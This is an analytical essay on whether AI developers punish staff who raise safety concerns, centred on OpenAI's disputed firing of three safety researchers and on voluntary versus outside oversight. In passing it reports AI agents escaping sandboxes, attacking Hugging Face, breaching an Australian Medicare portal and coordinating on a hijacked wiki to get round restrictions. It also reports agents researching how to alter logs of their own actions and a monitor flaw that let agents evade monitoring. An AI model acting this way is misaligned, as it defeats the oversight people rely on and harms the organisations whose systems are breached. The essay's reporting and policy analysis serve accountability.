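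Five days after the announcement, David Robinson, who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic that called the company's culture "broken". WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he argued that the big AI companies are not careful enough, that their safety controls repeatedly fail, and that they should meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The company also pointed to the pause in training.

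Robinson had years of direct experience, but he mainly criticises the culture of a whole company and industry, so his criticism can't establish whether OpenAI ignored any particular report. The pause in training and the Astra delay are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop when they recognise a danger, but they aren't evidence against his point that safety controls keep failing.

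## Are employees who speak up protected from punishment?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers three days after it held back a model because of its researchers' concerns. Mikita Balesni says he, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on which account is correct.

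### How the October 2026 dismissals came about

Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Before joining the company, the three had started a paper with researchers from across the industry. It called chain-of-thought monitoring a fragile opportunity.

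OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face hack independently, and Korbak became METR's technical contact inside the company. METR published its findings on 26 August, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. On 12 September, Sam Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says OpenAI set out to find the source of the leak. That month, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal,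 an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research, an outside organisation. Some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time.

OpenAI had reason to be nervous. Weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, and a competitor would pay a great deal for Astra's design. But the use of a setting that deletes messages isn't evidence of what they contained, since many people turn it on for ordinary privacy and only some have something to hide.

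OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Eight days later it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by the three but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

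### What the researchers say

Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over the way he had communicated with METR, a reason he was given only orally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. By his account, the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues explain in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and she couldn't log out herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

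Balesni's explanation, according to the Free Press Journal, is that he was "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". He had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which is difficult to do without talking to people at other organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

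All three deny leaking the Astra story. They argue they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

If Korbak's account of his meeting is accurate, OpenAI's public explanation left out the main ground for at least one dismissal. The three different reasons are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have found three separate violations, which would fit its description of a pattern. Or it may have decided to remove these people and then looked for grounds for dismissing each of them.

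The letter does not rule out that someone broke a rule. The researchers write that they do not "believe" they exceeded their job mandates, but Balesni judged for himself which details were too sensitive to share, and a security team could have judged differently. The researchers also write that Korbak made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. OpenAI calls the same policies clear. Anyone with a copy of the rules dated August could check which description is more accurate.

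### The letter to the safety committees

The three researchers sent their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published it on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give auditors less access. They also asked the company to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back.

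The last request would take little effort to grant. A page of rules could cover which evaluators staff may talk to, on which subjects and through which apps, and who must approve a document before it is shared outside the company. The rules would also help OpenAI, since an employee who broke one would find it hard to claim that nobody had explained it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers to eleven sets of questions by 13 November.

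Their letter also cites an earlier warning. According to The New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. There is no report that the company punished the two employees, so the episode is better evidence of whether it listened than of whether it retaliates.

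Twenty members of the minority party have little power to make a company answer them. The phrase "apparent whistleblowers" also suggests that the signatories had largely made up their minds. But their questions are the right ones, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell a serious leak from a technical breach.

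### Why colleagues may go quiet either way

Whether OpenAI retaliated depends on why it dismissed the three employees. Even if it did not retaliate, the dismissals could have discouraged their colleagues from speaking up if those colleagues believed it did. Most of them know only slightly more about the reasons than the public does.

The dismissals can deter even an employee who thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth about them. The employee in the earlier worked example, who stood to lose $1.8 million, would speak up given a 30% chance of fixing the problem and a 5% risk of punishment, because the expected benefit of $150,000 exceeded the expected cost of $110,000. After the dismissals, the risk is still 5% if they were justified, but 15% if they were retaliation. An employee who sees a one in four chance that they were retaliation will put the overall risk at 7.5%. This raises the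 expected cost to $155,000, which is more than the expected benefit, so the employee stays silent.

Uncertainty about what is forbidden adds to this. If OpenAI had shown that someone sent Astra's design to an outsider, staff would learn not to share model designs with outsiders, and an engineer with an ordinary safety complaint would have no reason to worry. Because OpenAI has not disclosed its grounds, an employee who wants to be safe has to avoid everything the three are known to have done, including legitimate conversations with METR. Wang said the message to remaining staff is that they could be next "without being told why".

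Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have already made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear from former colleagues, but they have an interest in the claim, and friends who are angry on their behalf are more likely to get in touch. OpenAI could point to the 394 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for tools to slow AI development, as a sign that staff can publicly disagree with the industry's direction. But they signed before the dismissals, and it is much harder to punish 394 people than three. Whether staff raised fewer safety concerns after 1 October would be better evidence than either, and OpenAI already has the figures.

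The company may be legally or practically unable to publish everything. Describing a leak can reveal the secret again, and employers usually avoid discussing former staff in public. But the company could show the full file to an outside lawyer whom both sides accept, and publish only the lawyer's conclusion.

### Three earlier disputes

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. It was not clear what information they were accused of leaking. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

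Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo the previous year warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said that after a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him, settled on a leak of material that contained nothing confidential, and told him that he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo. He had also declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman.

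Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He told Patel that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. It also said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. That conflicts with his account of the order of events, unless the two sides mean different incidents.

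His case is the closest to the October dismissals, since both involve an internal critic, a leak investigation and outside safety researchers. The resemblance could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against critics, or that safety researchers, who talk to outsiders more than most colleagues do, break those rules more often.

Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president in charge of product policy, in early January 2026. She had raised concerns about a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She doubted that the company could reliably block material that exploits children or keep minors away from the feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which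 she calls "absolutely false". The company praised her work and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Other staff and members of an advisory council on well-being also objected to adult mode. If the company dismissed none of them, that would help its case a little, though a vice-president can obstruct a product more effectively than a junior colleague. The discrimination claim should be relatively easy to test, because it concerns how she treated a particular person, who could give evidence.

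Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, according to the Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was promoted to a leading position within months. His lawsuit says he complained repeatedly that the company neglected safety, above all in its chatbot Grok. He says Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and then fired Kim in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to the claims.

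| Person | What they raised, and with whom | How soon dismissal followed | Stated ground | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security, with colleagues, managers and then directors | Months after the memo, by his account | Leaking information | None known |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Risks of adult mode to children, inside the company | Not established | Sex discrimination | None known |
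| Kim, xAI | Neglect of safety in Grok, with his supervisor | Just before a planned safety presentation | None made public when he sued | Lawsuit in a California court |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Monitoring of models and outside scrutiny, with colleagues, executives and directors | Not established, because they raised these over a long period | Mishandling sensitive information | Questions from members of Congress |

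Kim's dispute is the only one of these known to have reached court, and it may be the first in which managers testify under oath about why they dismissed an AI safety critic. Kim still has work, because the non-profit Center for AI Safety had just named him its president, but an engineer who wanted to keep working for big developers might find it harder to get hired after suing one.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

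Managers often have several reasons for dismissing someone. Suppose the engineer who found the empty test log is often late with her work. Her manager has tolerated this for a year, but a month after her report he decides to dismiss her. He may sincerely believe that the lateness is the reason, though he would have let it pass if she had never mentioned the log. If so, no document will record that her report influenced him.

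Broad confidentiality rules make it easier to punish employees who speak up, because many people break them. If three in ten safety researchers have ever told an outsider something they should not have, searching the phones of three researchers chosen at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one violation. Even a real violation would not explain why the company searched those phones. A court would want to know whether the company also searched the phones of colleagues who never criticised it, and whether it dismissed them for similar conduct.

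OpenAI says that in the October case it was responding to a breach of its rules, and the investigation reportedly started with a newspaper article, not with a safety complaint. The three specialised in monitoring, so they were natural people to question about a leak on the subject. But their criticism of the company's direction came from the same work as their expertise, so even a fair investigation into the article would have led to them.

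The company also holds most of the evidence. It has the emails in which managers discussed the dismissal, the investigator's notes and the records of how it treated other people, while a dismissed employee loses access to their work account. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over this evidence, but only after the employee has found a lawyer and a claim that a judge will let proceed. In the October case, if Greenblatt's chats with the researchers were automatically deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

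Timing is often the best clue to retaliation that an outsider has. A California law in force since 2024 presumes retaliation in some claims if the employer acted against the employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this. Kim's account of being dismissed just before a safety presentation is suggestive for the same reason. Timing is much less useful for people whose job is to raise concerns. A safety researcher who objects every month will always have objected shortly before being dismissed, even if the dismissal was for something unrelated, such as theft.

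### How the burden of proof changes the result

When a company had mixed motives for dismissing an employee and the evidence is thin, the outcome can depend on who has to prove what. Under the strictest common rule, the employee must show that the company would have kept them if they had not made the report. California's whistleblower rule requires the employee to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, but the company can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

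The table applies both rules to four invented cases. Courts do not put a number on "clear and convincing", so it assumes 75%.

| Case | Chance that the report contributed | Chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway | Employee must prove the report made the difference | California's whistleblower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good worker, angry manager | 90% | 30% | Employee wins | Employee wins |
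| Late worker, irritated manager | 60% | 65% | Company wins | Employee wins |
| Worker who also stole files | 60% | 90% | Company wins | Company wins |
| No good evidence of a link | 40% | 65% | Company wins | Company wins |

California's rule doesn't change the result in the clear cases, but it reverses it for the late worker, whose case resembles the engineer's. The company probably would have dismissed her anyway, but the rule requires stronger proof than that.

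Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman at PPG Architectural Finishes, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that a retailer could not return it. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge threw out his claim because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to show this. Under the state's whistleblower law, it held, an employee can win even if the company's stated reason is genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the firing.

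In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act do not have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate, only that their report contributed to the decision to punish them. Trevor Murray, an analyst at UBS, had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research. The bank dismissed him shortly afterwards, in 2012, and said it was cutting jobs. In February 2025, an appeals court threw out the jury verdict in his favor for the second time, because of the wording of a jury instruction, which meant he could face another trial 13 years after his dismissal.

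A favourable burden of proof also helps only if the law protects the report. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, a court might never consider whether the conversations contributed to his dismissal, because whistleblower laws generally don't cover disclosures to private safety groups. He would have a stronger case if he had also raised a possible breach of the law with a manager and relied on that. Kim's lawsuit appears to have been written with this in mind. It alleges that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, including discrimination, which brings a complaint about safety closer to the wording of the state's law.

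### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said that, as a result, they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

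The 82% figure covers at most a few dozen people and is based on allegations that were not individually verified. These employees had exposed frauds serious enough to become public, which their managers had often tried to hide. Someone who tells a sympathetic manager about a skipped test is much less likely to be punished. At an AI developer, the figure is more relevant to an employee who reveals that the chief executive lied about a model than to one who files an ordinary safety concern.

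Surveys of ordinary employees give lower figures for most years. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, asks workers who have reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. In the United States, 22% said yes in 2011, 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have risen that much in nine years, so part of the increase probably reflects changes in the survey or in what people call retaliation. Workers may also blame their report for a bad review they would have received anyway. Still, even the lowest figure is well above the 5% or 10% risk in the worked example, although most of the retaliation was presumably milder than losing $1.8 million.

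The record of legal claims is worse. Richard Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined more than 700 decisions by the US Department of Labor on retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. During the law's first three years, employees won 3.6% of the cases decided after an initial investigation by officials and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing before an administrative judge. The law already had the generous burden of proof that Murray later relied on. But Moberly found that officials had read its other requirements strictly, and sometimes wrongly, so many claims failed before anyone weighed the company's motives, for example because the employee had filed too late or worked for a company the law didn't cover.

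Results had not improved by 2008, when the Wall Street Journal counted 17 rulings for whistleblowers among 1,273 complaints since 2002. Officials had dismissed some complaints because the employees worked for subsidiaries of listed companies. Congress fixed several of these problems in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covered such subsidiaries, doubled the time limit for complaints from 90 to 180 days and confirmed the right to a jury trial. Moberly's percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how a claim would fare today, but more useful as a warning about new laws such as SB 53, whose protections courts have had little time to interpret.

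Win rates also leave out settlements. Employees with strong claims may accept a payment before any ruling, while weak claims go on to lose, so the low percentages understate how often the law helps. They also don't show that most employees who lost were wrong about why they were dismissed.

In the earlier example, an employee with a 10% risk of losing $1.8 million spoke up if they expected to recover the full loss in half of all cases. At a success rate of 3.6%, they would stay silent, because the expected cost of speaking up is about $193,500. That is well above the expected benefit of $150,000 and only slightly less than the cost with no legal protection. A settlement worth a third of the loss in most cases would not change that decision.

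### The reports nobody hears about

We can't tell from four disputes in less than three years how often AI developers punish people who speak up, because cases that are handled well rarely become public. When a company thanks an employee and runs the missing test, neither has a reason to contact a journalist. The researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra are an exception, known only because OpenAI announced the delay.

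News coverage can't show how often AI developers punish employees who speak up, because some of those punished may not go public. Suppose 400 employees of the big developers each make a serious safety report in a year. If the companies punish eight of them and four go public, newspapers will report four cases, and readers may conclude that speaking up ends careers, though 98% of the employees who made reports came to no harm. If the companies instead punish 80, mostly with smaller bonuses and dull assignments, and only the four who lost their jobs go public, newspapers will still report four cases, even though the share punished is 20% rather than 2%.

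Dismissed employees may also stay silent, however strong their case, because they want another job in the industry, need a reference, or have signed a settlement that binds them to secrecy. OpenAI's exit agreements kept many former staff quiet until 2024. An employee dismissed for good cause, meanwhile, may find it comforting or useful to say that the real reason was a safety concern. The public cases therefore include some strong complaints and perhaps some weak ones, in unknown proportions.

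Fraud research also misses cases that never become public. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Employees who noticed the other two-thirds may have kept quiet, or spoken up and been ignored or punished without anyone outside the company finding out.

### What evidence would settle it

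The investigation file would be the most useful document for judging the October dismissals. It should show when OpenAI opened the inquiry, who asked for it, whose phones the security team wanted to see, and which rule each researcher broke. If the company questioned everyone who knew about Astra's design and dismissed others for similar conduct, retaliation would look unlikely. But if it singled out three critics and ignored the same conduct in colleagues, its denial would be hard to believe. With OpenAI's permission, METR could help with Korbak's case by saying whether he told it anything beyond what the investigation required.

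A judge could obtain the file in a lawsuit, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could ask for it now. The committee would have to use investigators who do not report to the executives involved in the dismissals, since otherwise the investigators would be reviewing their own bosses.

Assessing whether employees who speak up are generally protected requires data on people whose cases never made the news. A developer could give an auditor the names of everyone who raised a safety concern in a given year, and the auditor could compare them with colleagues who had similar jobs, seniority and past reviews. After two years, the auditor would publish how many in each group had left, been promoted or received a below-average bonus, without naming anyone. If 25% of those who spoke up had left, compared with 15% of their colleagues, the company would need to explain the difference.

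Even that comparison could mislead, because people who raise concerns may already be unhappier and leave by choice. The auditor would need to separate resignations from dismissals and ask those who resigned why they left. A single developer might also have too few reports to support a conclusion. With 60 people in each group, a difference of ten percentage points is six extra departures, which could be due to chance, so several developers would have to pool their figures.

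## Do company arrangements replace outside accountability?

Outsiders can't compare what happens to employees who speak up with what happens to their colleagues unless the developer tells them who spoke up. Most outside checks on AI developers similarly depend on the developer's permission. This dependence is a minor problem if voluntary arrangements lead to binding ones, but a serious one if legislators conclude from them that nothing more is necessary.

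Company arrangements could replace outside accountability or help bring it about. A legislator who hears that developers have hired auditors may move on to another subject. Or the legislator may copy the arrangement into a bill. That is easier than inventing a rule, and companies that already follow the arrangement have less reason to oppose the bill.

### What voluntary rules do to regulation

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested the first possibility in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

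If the result carries over to AI, a pledge by all the leading developers will reduce demand for a law more than a pledge by just one. But people in an experiment react to a programme right after it is described to them, without also seeing a run of alarming news about the industry. The study also can't show how long the effect lasts.

Less demand for regulation can do harm if voluntary programmes don't work as well as laws. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association started after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of safety and environmental practice but faced no explicit penalties if they didn't. King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more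 slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without sanctions. AI pledges to governments have the same weakness, as the missing Seoul frameworks suggest.

The evidence for the second possibility is mostly a sequence of events. Safety frameworks were voluntary for about two years before California made them compulsory for large developers. Outside testing has followed a similar path. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework as promising independent evaluation "when available and feasible" and Anthropic's as promising it "as appropriate". The rules go further than these promises. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois will require annual outside audits.

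The order of events can't prove that the pledges caused the laws. California's legislature had already passed the tougher SB 1047, and SB 53 leaves much of each framework's content to the developer. Voluntary frameworks may therefore have made a law both easier to pass and weaker. I think this is more likely than either effect alone.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents are a better test of whether companies can be left to report on themselves. Hugging Face, which stopped the July attack by itself, reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that a week or more passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

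In a September letter to Sam Altman, Rep. Casar's office set out a timeline of earlier warnings, based on reports published by then. According to that timeline, OpenAI's agents first got past the company's barrier to the internet on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued each time.

In the next case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over an abandoned German programming wiki and used it for weeks to exchange messages, including tips for getting around their restrictions. In a 9 September letter to Altman, Democratic senator Blumenthal (2026) put the number of posts at nearly 20,000. The researchers believed that OpenAI had known by June and had cut off the agents' access. Nolan also reports that the company knew for months and disclosed nothing until the researchers did. OpenAI has conceded that it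 needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

In a third case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Around the end of September, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, including a second case involving the Australian government.

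| Incident | What OpenAI revealed | What outside organisations revealed | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | Its models' responsibility, on 21 July, and fuller accounts in August | Hugging Face found the attack; METR reported on 26 August that about 700 agents took part | Members of Congress asked for logs and a count of earlier escapes |
| German wiki, known to OpenAI by June according to the researchers | Nothing before the researchers published | Researchers found the posts by early September | Blumenthal asked when OpenAI knew and why it had not disclosed the case |
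| Australian Medicare portal, June | The breach, about three months later | No known role | Australia's prime minister criticised the delay and the breach |

Some delay is reasonable, because a company needs time to work out what happened and announcing a security flaw before fixing it helps attackers. OpenAI's acknowledgement on 21 July came ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began, which is hard to criticise on its own. A three-month delay is much harder to defend when the affected organisation needs to check whether anyone took its data.

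Charnock and colleagues describe similar problems at Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems in three cases during security tests. Anthropic initially missed the break-ins, then disclosed them after OpenAI's announcement. The disclosure is some evidence that companies can report on themselves, though the Hugging Face attack had given every developer a strong reason to check its records.

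Government inquiries have so far revealed fewer new facts than the victims and researchers have. Casar called OpenAI's 31 August answer insufficient. He still wanted to know, among other things, how often models had reached the internet without permission, whether OpenAI had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests, and how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework. Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would help show whether the committee supervises the company or mostly hears about problems afterwards.

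California's attorney general has stronger powers than these members of Congress, but the state says its subpoenas produced little that wasn't already public. Even the US Senate has relied partly on a private evaluator, METR, for information. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the organization's written testimony on 30 September.

Employees knew more than any of these outsiders. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Yet no employee is known to have revealed the Hugging Face, wiki or Medicare case first. Outsiders could find the first two because the agents left traces on other people's systems. If a company switches off monitoring during an internal test, outsiders have no such traces to investigate. The public then depends on the company, its employees, or an evaluator with access to its records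 to disclose what happened.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In March 2026, a staff member from the evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several unknown weaknesses, including one that let agents avoid monitoring after a change to a single setting. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it. An outside tester working only with a finished model would probably have missed both.

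The investigation at OpenAI was more urgent and more restricted. Two METR employees and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at the company in July and August. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and provide more data.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope. Almost all the data the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so critics who say they saw only a week of data are nearly right, although the agreed period was longer. If OpenAI did cut off the agents' access to the German wiki by June, most of that episode also fell outside the period.

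METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. I doubt the credits did much to soften its findings, because it needed them to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. For example, METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

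The greater pressure on METR came from its need for future invitations. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected its drafting and redaction decisions. This unusually frank admission is a good reason not to treat an invited investigation as equivalent to an official one, even when the investigators are honest and capable.

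The report still showed the public that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and that many had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. Casar dismissed the exercise as the work of "hand-picked investigators" under supervision. He was right that they were hand-picked, but much of the evidence in his letter came from their report and others.

### The promises of permanent access

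On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something closer to permanent inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they would also have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive or confidential material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

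*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the work had begun by November and calls for legislation to require embedded evaluators at other companies. This call supports the view that voluntary practice can lead to regulation. It is also consistent with self-interest, since a company that already pays for evaluators gains if its competitors must pay too. The legislation would give the public the same inspections whatever the motive.

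Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Anthropic invites its evaluators and could in principle stop doing so, while a bank's supervisors work for a government agency that the bank cannot replace with a friendlier one.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms to make this dependence less of a problem. Evaluators would stay in place continuously, see what the company's risk staff see, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have to explain any refusal of access. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and take no payment that depends on what they find. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board and, as the arrangement matures, to a government body if the board failed to act.

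An embedded evaluator, like an auditor, could find the engineer's empty test log without her help. She could also point it out in an interview or over lunch. Charnock and colleagues note that informal conversations may reveal concerns staff have not raised with management. They count this as both a risk for the developer and a source of information for the evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. They recommend protection from retaliation for evaluators who report serious dangers to the authorities. Employees who speak to the evaluators need a similar written assurance, especially at OpenAI, where one of the researchers dismissed in October says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

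When access is voluntary, a developer that lets in outside evaluators takes a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids, because what the evaluators find could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law requiring access from every large developer would remove the secretive competitor's advantage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

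The accord includes outside auditors as well as internal ones, so the summary is a little harsh. In early December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what controls those auditors should expect to find.

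An auditor that a company hires and pays can still be useful. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but American law bars those auditors' senior staff from taking certain top financial jobs at a client for a year, and audit firms must disclose relationships that could affect their independence. AI auditors will need comparable rules, or a company could choose the firm that scrutinized it least.

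| Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may publish | Can staff speak freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI gave free model credits | Its conclusions, with OpenAI able to redact non-public information | Staff answered questions, but OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact for disputed reasons |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Depends on the evaluator; METR's policy is to take no fee | Findings without Anthropic's editorial control, subject to limited redactions | Evaluators get access to staff, but staff still need a clear promise of protection |
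| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | The developer, by agreement with the evaluator | Payment allowed, but not tied to findings | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Interviews, meetings and message channels, with a risk of self-censorship |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | Likely to depend on the contract and the coming standards | Likely to depend on the contract and the coming standards |

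In every row of the table, the developer chooses who checks it. Better publication rules reduce the harm this can do, because readers can judge a detailed report for themselves, but they don't help if a developer never invites anyone in to check.

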